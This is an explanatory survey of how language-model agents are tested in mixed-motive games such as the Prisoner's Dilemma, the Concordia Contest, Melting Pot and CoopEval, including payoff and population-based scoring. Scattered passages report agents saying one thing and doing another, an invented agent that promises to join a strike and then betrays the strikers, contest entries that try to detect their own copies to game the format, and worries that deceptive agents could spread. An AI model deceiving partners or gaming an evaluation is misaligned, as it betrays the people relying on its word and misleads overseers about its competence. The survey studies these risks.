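# Measuring the social and cooperative intelligence of language-model agents in mixed-motive games with human and AI partners

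## Mixed-motive games and what the tests try to measure

In a mixed-motive game, the outcome depends on the choices of two or more parties whose interests partly agree and partly conflict. When a buyer and a seller haggle over a used car, for example, both would rather trade than walk away, but a lower price helps the buyer and hurts the seller. Social scientists have used such games to study human cooperation since the 1950s, usually in simple versions with a few possible moves and a number of points for each outcome.

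Researchers now give the same games to language-model agents, which are large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, combined with code and prompts that let them take actions over several steps. People have begun to use these agents to bargain, share resources and make agreements with other people, and with other agents whose users want something different. The tests are meant to show whether the agents do this well. Researchers disagree about what "well" means, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the games work.

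### Between pure conflict and pure teamwork

The term "mixed-motive game" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) illustrates the idea with Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win by picking the same station, whichever it is, they are partners with a coordination problem. In the mixed case, they must still pick the same station to win anything, but Holmes earns more at one station and Moriarty earns more at another. "Mixed-motive" describes this relation between the players, part partnership and part rivalry, rather than any confusion in either player about what he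 wants.

A test of social skill based only on pure conflict or pure teamwork leaves something out. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. Schelling pointed out that promises and suggestions have no place in such a game, since any message that helped the sender would hurt the receiver, who does best to ignore it. A program can play chess better than any human without ever making an agreement. Pure teamwork takes skill, because partners may struggle to read each other's plans, but nobody on the team gains by cheating.

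Problems of trust, deception and commitment arise in mixed-motive games, where players' interests partly align and partly conflict. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, argued that most situations are of this kind. If two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. AI research had long leaned towards conflict. Using keywords to classify papers roughly by topic, Dafoe and colleagues estimated that 10–15% of multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers.

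### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the best-known mixed-motive game, two players, here Ana and Ben, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives their points, with Ana's first. The numbers come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to test language models.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

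A player's best response is the action that earns that player the most, given what the others do. If Ben cooperates, Ana gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is her best response either way, and the same is true for Ben. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning that it earns less than some other action whatever the co-player does.

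A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to defection and get 3 points instead of 2. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 points each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. Games in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

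An agent told to earn as many points as it can in a single round should therefore defect. If it cooperates, it has made a mistake, or its behaviour reflects something that the points leave out, such as a habit of niceness picked up in training. The cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player cooperates, cannot distinguish between these explanations by itself.

### When repetition makes cooperation pay

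Most dealings between people are repeated. Schelling observed in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) places this observation at the start of a long line of work on repeated games. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is easy to work out when the future loss outweighs the gain from cheating.

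The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, since nothing follows. Their choices in the round before could then not affect the last round, so both would defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A test can avoid this by continuing the game after each round with a fixed continuation probability, written $\delta$ (delta). At $\delta = 0.8$, there is always an 80% chance of another round.

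Now suppose Ben plays a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for good. If Ana cooperates throughout, she gets 2 points now, 2 more with probability $\delta$, 2 more with probability $\delta^2$, and so on, which adds up to

$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta}.$$

If she defects now, she gets 3 points at once. Ben then defects in every later round, and the best she can do is defect as well, for 1 point each time. Her total is

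$$3 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperation is at least as good when $\frac{2}{1-\delta} \geq 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$. Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $2 \geq 3 - 2\delta$, so $\delta \geq 1/2$. By defecting, Ana gains 1 point today and loses 1 point in every round that follows. At a continuation probability of one half, she can expect exactly one more round, so the gain and the expected loss are equal. Ben's threat is also believable, because once both players have switched to defection, each is giving a best response to the other and neither has a reason to stop defecting.

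When $\delta$ is above one half, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it is not guaranteed. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however long the game is likely to last, because neither player can gain by being the only one to cooperate. Players still have to coordinate on the better equilibrium. Below one half, the argument for cooperating fails, so if an agent cooperates as readily at $\delta = 0.1$ as at $\delta = 0.9$, something else must explain its cooperation.

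### Groups, and other kinds of conflict

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of three players has 1 point and may keep it or put it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three, whether they contributed or not.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – | 4.5 |
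| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |

A point in the pot returns only half a point to the player who gave it, so contributing is a dominated action, although the group earns the most when everyone contributes. If all three players use grim trigger in the repeated game, contributing is at least as good as free-riding when $\frac{1.5}{1-\delta} \geq 2 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$, which again gives $\delta \geq 1/2$. The threat is less targeted than before, though, because contributors can punish a free-rider only by ceasing to contribute, which also hurts the other contributors.

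The stag hunt measures a player's confidence in their partner. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a smaller hare alone. Hunting the stag together is the best outcome and a Nash equilibrium, but both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, and hunters who doubt their partner will choose the hare. The game is not a social dilemma in the strict sense, because neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who is willing to hunt the stag.

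The two players in the trust game have different roles. An investor decides how much money to entrust to a second player, the money grows, and the second player decides whether to share the proceeds. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, if the investor entrusts the full amount and the second player shares, both end up with 10. If the second player keeps everything instead, that player gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. Sharing is therefore a dominated action, and an investor who realizes this holds the money back, which leaves each player with 4.

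The traveler's dilemma takes more steps of the same reasoning. Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns it minus $2. Undercutting a rival who charges $5 by $1 earns a seller $6 instead of $5, and undercutting one who charges $4 earns $5 instead of $4. The same reasoning applies at each lower price until both charge $2.

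In a shared-resource game, several players draw on one stock, such as the fish in a lake, and the remaining stock grows before the next round. Each player earns more in the current round by taking more. If together they take too much, the stock collapses and everyone's income ends, so taking less in later rounds may not repair the damage from early overuse.

In bargaining games, players try to agree on how to divide something and are worse off if they fail. Each side has to weigh a larger share against the risk of no deal, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it. Schelling noticed that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, for instance by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, but that two bargainers who commit to incompatible demands this way may end up with nothing.

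Hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Avalon assign some players to a secret team. The other players must work out who is on that team from what people say and how they vote, while its members lie to stay hidden. These games do not fit the mixed-motive category well, because teammates share the same interests and the two teams' interests are completely opposed. Testers include them because most players do not know whether the person talking to them is a teammate or an opponent.

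### How a language model plays

A language model produces text, so it needs code around it to play a game. In a typical round, the code prompts the model with the rules, the points for each outcome, the history of earlier rounds and the goal. The code then finds the chosen move in the model's reply, combines it with the co-players' moves, calculates the points and adds the result to the history for the next prompt.

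The surrounding code, or scaffolding, can do much more than this. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe an agent's policy as LLM(*f*(*o*)). An observation *o* passes through a scaffolding function *f*, which may store memories, do arithmetic or enforce rules, and the model responds to the output. Entrants to their contest submitted only the scaffolding, so nobody could win by using a more expensive model. A score from any such test measures the model and its scaffolding together.

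Small choices in the prompt affect what the test measures. Language models' training data includes a lot of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that recognises the name may give the textbook answer. Tewolde and colleagues leave out the games' usual names and replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels. They also let the model state a probability for each move and use code to draw the move, because models are poor at acting randomly even when they can describe a random strategy correctly. They tell each model to maximise its own points. Without that instruction, the game would measure the model's default inclinations more than its strategic competence.

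Some tests let the players exchange messages before they move. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk when they are non-binding and don't directly affect payoffs. In theory, cheap talk doesn't change the outcome of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, since defection earns more whatever anyone has promised. But repeated games have several equilibria, and talk can help players settle on the same one.

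### Choosing the co-players

The agent under test, called the focal agent, needs other players. The simplest arrangement is self-play, in which copies of one model play each other. Self-play also makes the agent look best, because copies tend to share conventions and interpret ambiguous situations the same way. In cross-play, different models play each other, often in every possible pairing, so an agent has to cope with partners whose habits differ from its own.

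Scripted co-players follow a strategy that the tester wrote in advance, such as always cooperating or cooperating only with those who cooperate. The tester therefore knows what a good response would look like. Smith and colleagues used scripted players in two modes. In "resident" mode, copies of the focal agent are the majority and the scripted players are the minority. In "visitor" mode, the focal agent is in the minority and has to fit in with the majority's habits. However, scripts cover only the behaviour their author thought of.

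Human co-players are the most expensive and, for agents that will deal with the public, the most relevant. The experiment in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* needed 1,152 participants. The machine penalty, a known complication, is people's tendency to cooperate less with a machine than with a person.

Tewolde and colleagues make a point that predates language models: in mixed-motive games, there is no independent measure of how good an agent is, only its performance relative to some population.

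### Where the tests come from

Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported a tournament of the repeated game among computer programs, which he had solicited mainly from game theorists. Each of the 14 entries played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The winner, tit for tat, was one of the simplest entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat also won a second tournament, which had 63 strategies and match lengths that the players did not know. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and the victim 0. The grim-trigger threshold for those payoffs is again one half, and the announced continuation probability was above 0.99, well over what is needed to sustain cooperation. Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to never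 defecting first, retaliating, forgiving, not trying to outscore the other player, and being simple.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving program code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. Many readers took Axelrod's results to mean that tit for tat is the best way to play, but a different random draw could have led them to another conclusion.

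The field of entrants mattered more than luck. People who entered the second tournament already knew that tit for tat had won the first, and many designed programs to cooperate with it. On average the programs cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, tit for tat lost its lead and finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. In a field of 272 strategies, programs trained by computer took most of the top places, and the best of the original 63 came sixteenth. Rankings of language models based on their results against one another may also change with the field.

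Axelrod's programs played only other programs. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tested whether an algorithm could also cooperate with people in games it had not been tuned for. They first compared 25 existing algorithms across the full range of two-player, two-move games. Tit-for-tat variants did well in prisoner's dilemmas but poorly in other games. Only S++ ranked near the top on all six measures. It quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but when paired with people in four repeated games, it reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. This shows that success in self-play need not carry over to play with people, although the people in the study did not cooperate consistently with each other either.

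Crandall and colleagues suspected that S++ was missing a way to communicate with its partners. S++ switches among ready-made strategies, so they could attach messages to each strategy describing what it was about to do. The new version, S#, continually estimates the payoff it can achieve, sets aside strategies that could not achieve it, and prefers the remaining strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal. Across three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the final study, with 66 volunteers and three games, allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell whether their partner was human.

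Pairs of S# did even better, and far better than pairs of people. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the study, traces the gap to two human habits. Many people abandoned cooperation after it was working, and almost always lost points by doing so, and a sizable number broke their promises. The algorithm's messages came from its plans, so it usually did what it had announced. A language model has no built-in link between what it writes to a partner and what it does next. It can also write anything, while S# and its human partners chose from a fixed list of phrases.

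By 2020 there was enough work of this kind for Dafoe and colleagues to propose "Cooperative AI" as a research field. They defined its problem as helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and grouped the abilities this requires into four kinds: understanding what others believe and want, communicating with them, making commitments they can rely on, and building institutions such as norms and rules. They also warned that these abilities have uncooperative uses. A group that cooperates well can exclude outsiders, and making credible promises takes much the same skill as making credible threats.

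### Four views of what to score

The agenda set a goal for the field but did not settle how to grade a single agent. Testers have since used four approaches. The first measures how well an agent finds and secures gains for itself and for partners it has never met, as Smith and colleagues set out to do in the Concordia Contest. The second, used in CoopEval, fixes the rules of the game and counts the points an agent earns, so the agent gets credit for cooperating only when that increases its own points. The third has observers, often other language models, rate the agent's conduct from transcripts, as in the role-played social scenarios of the SOTOPIA benchmark. The fourth judges an agent's choices by comparing them with what humans do in the same game.

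## Scoring mutual gains with unfamiliar partners

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A chess program rates poorly by this standard because it pursues one goal in one environment. Smith and colleagues extended this definition as the basis for the Concordia Contest. They argued that because an agent's surroundings include other agents, cooperative intelligence must cover a wide range of co-players as well as environments. They also narrowed the goals to mutual gains, outcomes that leave both the agent and its co-players better off.

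To meet this standard, an agent has to notice that a deal is possible and work out what the other side will accept, without leaving itself open to cheating. A cooperation rate from a single game measures little of this, since a player that always cooperates gets a perfect rate even if defectors exploit it. Self-play is also a poor guide, because people who use an agent to act for them seldom choose its partners and need to know how it performs with strangers.

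### Melting Pot and the case for strangers

The contest took its method from Melting Pot, a test suite for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road, among human drivers and competitors' cars, or will become the majority, so they have to drive well in both cases.

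Researchers test image classifiers on pictures held back from training. Doing the same for games takes a lot of work, because each new test requires a new game. Leibo and colleagues avoided this by changing the other players, which changes the task. They called the physical setting and its rules the substrate, and the players supplied by the tester the background population. Each combination of the two is a test scenario. Agents could train in a substrate without limit but never met the background population before the test. The suite began with 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, most of them mixed-motive.

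An early result showed that self-play scores can miss weaknesses that appear with unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own rewards and others ("prosocial" agents) on the group's average reward. In a version of the stag hunt, prosocial agents built on two of the learning algorithms did about as well in self-play as their selfish counterparts. With unfamiliar co-players, they scored much closer to an agent that moves at random, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors exploited them. But selfish training wasn't better in every game. In a game where players pick berries but someone has to clean the river for the berries to grow, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

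Unfamiliar partners can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, has to guess which. They share a reward of 10 if he is right and a loss of 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off, which doesn't affect the reward, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which reduces the reward by 5. If both know what the light means, signalling earns 10. If they don't, Bob has to guess at random and they earn 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall for a guaranteed 5. Gemini 3 Pro noted in its written reasoning that any code would be arbitrary, but still picked "on means cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on means dog" to be the natural reading. Gemini 3 Pro did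 well with copies of itself, which all used the same code.

Adapting to new environments and adapting to new partners seem to be separate difficulties. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained across many environments coped well with new goal locations in a foraging task, but their scores dropped with a new partner. A test that varied only the environment would have missed that drop.

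### The Concordia protocol

Concordia adapts the Melting Pot design to language. Its software runs stories like a tabletop role-playing game. Players write what they try to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens and tells each player what they observe. Each agent plays a character with memories, a personality and a social position, which the entrants did not know in advance.

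A Concordia scenario $G$ combines a substrate $E$, a strategy $\rho$ for the background players, and a mode. A focal strategy $\pi$ receives the score $s(G, \pi)$ in that scenario. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, and the scenario can test whether they keep cooperating when a few players are uncooperative. In visitor mode, the focal agent is in the minority, and the scenario tests whether it can recognise a custom it did not help create.

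The designers decided beforehand which patterns of play are cooperative in each setting. As Smith and colleagues define the protocol, the score depends on the proportion of all players, focal and background, who take part in such a pattern.

In an invented example, five workers each decide whether to strike, and the boss raises wages if at least four do. The focal agent always strikes and never discusses it. The background workers strike only if a colleague has asked them to and promised to join in.

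| | Focal agents | Background workers | Strikers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Resident mode | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Visitor mode | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

The agent appears to perform perfectly in self-play. As a resident, it still wins the raise, though without the fifth worker, but as a visitor it walks out alone and loses a day's pay without changing anything. An agent that asked its colleagues first would score 1.0 in every row. Both agents have a cooperation rate of 100%, but the difference between them matters most when the focal agent depends on strangers.

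In practice, the contest scored agents by their individual returns. A language model assigned each agent points for what had happened in the story, a method with its own sources of error. Smith and colleagues reasoned that these points could stand in for cooperation because they had designed the settings so that agents needed to cooperate skilfully to do well. But individual returns can rank agents differently from a count of cooperators. In the invented strike, a visitor could promise to join, persuade all four colleagues to strike, and then go to work. The strike succeeds, and the visitor collects a day's wages that the strikers lose. Counting cooperators gives the visitor 0.8 and an honest organiser 1.0, but the visitor has the higher individual return. The contest's own labour setting runs over several days, so colleagues can respond to a betrayal, which makes it less profitable but does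 not rule it out.

### Five settings and one small model

The contest used five settings, each with variations in time, place and number of players. The last column lists the skills the organisers expected each setting to require.

| Setting | What the players do | Expected skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, with time to talk before each decision | Persuasion, calculation, convention following, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
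| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labour action | Workers choose each day between striking for higher wages and earning that day's pay | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
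| State formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side | Negotiation, persuasion |

During the development phase, in autumn 2024, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on a public leaderboard. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios with new background players, a few of them deliberately uncooperative. These scenarios were new versions of the same five settings, so the contest tested how well agents generalised to unfamiliar players more severely than how well they generalised to new kinds of problem.

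Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model that the organisers chose for its performance at a low price. Because the model was the same for all entries, their differences come from scaffolding. The winning agent, by Taehun Cha of Korea University, looked for common ground among the other players while tracking its own expected profit. The third-place agent rated the potential loss from each possible action from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the lowest expected loss.

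The model's weaknesses affected every entry. Participants complained that agents said one thing and then did another. In one haggling log, a seller says she paid two coins apiece for some bruised apples, offers them at one and a half, and then drops to one and a quarter. If she was telling the truth, she sold at a loss and the trade was not a mutual gain, but the language model that summarised the log praised her for balancing assertiveness and flexibility.

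### What the contest found

The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. To make scenarios comparable, Smith and colleagues rescaled the points so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average score was 0.426, but results varied widely between scenarios, and the average in one was close to 0.9.

The organisers also ran ready-made agents for comparison, including one called the "rational agent". The Cooperative AI Foundation, which ran the event with Google DeepMind and several universities, reports in its summary, *Concordia Contest*, that 15 submissions did better than the best of these baselines. But in Smith and colleagues' statistical comparison, only five agents did significantly better than the rational agent, so the other leads could be due to chance.

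Rankings also changed when the co-players changed. After the evaluation, the top five entries and the baseline rational agent played a final round against one another. MegaMind, which switched between several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, had come first in the evaluation. In the final, it came last of the six by Elo rating, an estimate of strength based on who beats whom, though three other ranking methods put it fourth. Cha's agent, fourth by Elo in the evaluation, came first in the final by every method. If cooperative intelligence is a general ability, a good measure of it should produce rankings that change less than these did when the co-players change.

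### From scores to skills

To find out where agents struggled, the organisers tagged the scenarios with the skills they expected them to require. They pre-registered the tags before the contest began so that they could not fit them to the failures. They then used a regression to estimate how much each tag lowered an agent's expected score, allowing the effect to differ between agents. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by between 10 and 20 percentage points.

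The figures for individual tags are hard to trust because the tags overlap. In the list of settings, convention following appears only in the reality show, so the drop in scores attributed to it could come from anything else that makes the reality show hard. Coordination, hidden information and social networks all appear only in the pub setting. Unless scenarios within a setting carried different tags, there is no way to separate their effects. The finding that agents did worse where the organisers expected cooperation to be demanding is better supported than the finding that a particular tag, such as persuasion, was the cause.

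An ability profile goes a step further and estimates the skills of each agent. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, explain the calculation using data from the 2023 Melting Pot Contest, the forerunner of Concordia for reinforcement-learning agents. For each skill $j$, the agent has an ability $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1. It also has a base chance $b$ of doing well when a scenario does not require a skill. The expected score $\Lambda$ is a product with one factor per skill:

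$$\Lambda = \prod_j \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario requires skill } j \\ b & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

As a made-up example, suppose there are only two skills, and an agent has a base chance of 0.9 and abilities of 0.5 at reciprocity and 0.8 at convention following. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in a scenario that requires neither skill, 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in one that requires only reciprocity, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 in one that requires both. Since the factors multiply, strength in one skill cannot make up for weakness in another. In a real analysis, only the scores are known, so the software estimates the abilities that would make those scores likely. Using the estimates to predict scores left out of the estimation provides a check.

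Applied to the Melting Pot Contest, this method exposed a flaw in the contest. The top entries had high base chances, meaning they did well where the scenario made no special demand on cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities at reciprocity and convention following. The winner used hand-written rules for particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues concluded that leading teams may have gained much of their edge in scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage. The case for scoring mutual gains assumes that an agent can do well only by finding them, which seems to have been untrue in this contest.

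In Concordia, persuasion was the main ability that separated the top agents from the rational agent, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. But Smith and colleagues built these ability profiles only from tags associated with lower scores. The tags were pre-registered, but this selection among them came later, so hindsight could have influenced it. The profiles also cover only agents whose held-out scores the method predicted reasonably well. For some of the excluded agents, always guessing the agent's average score was more accurate than the method.

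### Who decides what is cooperative

Economists have long disagreed about how to compare one person's benefit with another's. Smith and colleagues avoided the question by sorting strategies into cooperative and uncooperative ones in advance. Few people would object to their sorting in a stag hunt. The labour setting is more contentious, because the designers treat striking as the cooperative choice even though the workers' gain is the boss's loss. By the same reasoning, an agreement between two merchants to keep prices high counts as a mutual gain, even though their customers pay more.

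The contest's call for entries, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, defines cooperative intelligence more broadly, as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. A score based on the focal agent's returns cannot measure its effect on social welfare. As a partial remedy for Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues had proposed reporting how much the background players earned and how equally they shared it. This would reveal when an agent prospers at its co-players' expense, but not when it joins them in harming outsiders.

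Several participants reported that their agents scored markedly higher in development than in the final evaluation, which suggests that they had overfitted the agents to the practice scenarios. This supports the use of held-out tests, since practice scores alone would have overstated the agents' ability. It also means that the low average partly reflects how people built the agents, so it is not an upper limit on what the model could do. A few entrants tried to exploit the format. Sherlock and Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of themselves, which would help in resident mode, where copies are the majority, but they ranked only 23rd and 20th out of 26 by Elo rating in the evaluation.

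Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the contest took place entirely in text. This matters less for an agent that negotiates by email than for one that has to read faces or share a road.

### Later contests and newer models

The published Concordia results cover only Gemma 2 9B, which was far behind the best models by the time the paper appeared in December 2025. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a comparable 2025 contest in which 944 agents from 76 teams played four games, and one division allowed any model. In the track that combined three of the games, an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning finished ahead of entries that relied on prompting GPT-5. Concordia's rules excluded that kind of training.

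However, MindGames did not score mutual gains, even in its three-player repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The player or players with the highest total received +1, and everyone else received −1. Three players who always cooperated would tie and receive +1 each, but so would three who always defected, and a lone defector among cooperators would win outright. The *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026* is closer to the situations Concordia was meant to represent. Its agents bargain, negotiate and persuade in live games against other agents and human players.

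The newest models have made large gains with unfamiliar partners in games where everyone shares the same reward. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a program that plays the game, test it against copies of itself and revise it. They then paired programs from independent runs. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, agents from ordinary self-play training averaged 172 points with their own partners and 36 with partners from another training run. Programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 with copies of themselves and 191 with programs from other runs. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together. The models remembered little of the benchmark, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of its six kitchens.

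The improvement is uneven. In the cat-and-dog game, where models choose each move directly, Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. In Overcooked, no cook can earn more by letting a partner down, so we can't tell from the programs' success there how they would treat a stranger in a game that rewards betrayal.

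## Scoring by payoffs and the rules of the game

In the Concordia Contest, a language model awarded the points and the organisers decided what counted as cooperative. Reasonable people could dispute either judgement. A second approach avoids both by having the tester fix the rules and payoffs, tell each agent its goal, and leave the scoring to a program.

### The case for counting points

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) presents a suite of 22 social games and defends this approach mainly as a better way to measure. Most conversations have no correct answer, so testers often ask a language model to grade them. These judges are known to favour answers because of their position or length, or because they wrote the answers themselves. In a game with fixed rules, anyone who replays the record gets the same score.

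An exact score also lets researchers test what causes success. In He and colleagues' Werewolf experiments, villagers played by GPT-5-mini won 96% of games. When the experimenters removed the discussion phase and dealt the same roles again, the villagers won 30% of games. Discussion also lets a model reason in writing before it votes, so in a third version each player wrote its thoughts privately instead. The villagers won only 22% of those games, so the benefit came from hearing from the other players.

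The other argument is that people who send an agent to bargain want a good deal, and they usually can't choose the other side or vouch for its ethics. Tewolde and colleagues point out that prompting or training models to be kind works only if users and developers choose to do it. An agent that is kind when it gains nothing from it will also earn less than its rivals, and people who compare results will stop using it. Cooperation that serves each agent's own goal doesn't have this weakness. On this view, a good agent finds ways to cooperate when the rules make cooperation worthwhile, and the marketplace or platform's designers must write such rules.

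By this logic, an agent playing for its own points makes a mistake if it cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, although some researchers see defection as the failure.

### Why no score is independent of the co-players

Even a score that everyone agrees on may depend on who else was playing. In a two-player game of pure conflict, such as chess, a perfect player can guarantee a certain result against any opponent, and a tester could in principle measure how far an agent falls short of it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same measure would perversely favor always defecting, because that guarantees 1 point per round, the most a player can guarantee. Earning 2 points per round requires a partner who cooperates, so any score that rewards doing so must depend on the partners.

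For example, grim trigger might face a player that always defects in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.8, where a match lasts five rounds on average. Grim trigger gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, an average of 0.8 per round. The defector gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, an average of 1.4. The table gives the average points per round for the player named on the left.

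| | Against grim trigger | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Always defect** | 1.4 | 1 |

The simplest measure is the mean payoff over all match-ups. If the test includes one copy of each strategy, and each also plays against itself, grim trigger averages (2 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.4 and always defect averages (1.4 + 1) / 2 = 1.2. If the test instead includes four copies of always defect and one of grim trigger, the same two strategies rank in the opposite order, with grim trigger averaging 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04 and always defect averaging 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.08.

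Researchers who report a mean payoff are therefore in effect assuming a population in which every agent they tested is equally common. Tewolde and colleagues tested six configurations, but two of them were Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, so that one model makes up a third of the population in their averages.

### Fitness when successful models spread

Equal shares are unlikely to last, because people switch to agents that get better results. *Replicator dynamics*, a tool from evolutionary biology, simulates this switching. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies it to games between programs that can read each other's code. The motive is safety, because agents in use could drift towards exploitation, whatever their original objectives, if deceptive strategies consistently beat cooperative ones.

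In the version that Tewolde and colleagues used, each strategy $i$ has a share $x_i$ of the population and earns an average payoff $f_i$ against the current mix. Its share after one update is

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\, e^{0.1 f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{0.1 f_j}}.$$

The numerator increases with the payoff, and the denominator makes the shares add up to 1. The factor 0.1 sets the speed. Starting from equal shares of the two strategies in the table, the numerators are

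- grim trigger: 0.5 × $e^{0.14}$ = 0.5751
- always defect: 0.5 × $e^{0.12}$ = 0.5637

Dividing by their sum, 1.1388, gives grim trigger a new share of 50.5%. The change is small, but it compounds because grim trigger now plays against itself more often, which increases its payoff lead. After 1,000 updates, the number Tewolde and colleagues ran, almost no defectors remain. The researchers then report each model's *fitness*, its payoff against the final population, which here is 2 for grim trigger and 1.4 for always defect.

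In the one-shot game, by contrast, unconditional cooperators in an evenly split population average 1 point and defectors average 2, so the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 47.5% in the first update and keeps falling.

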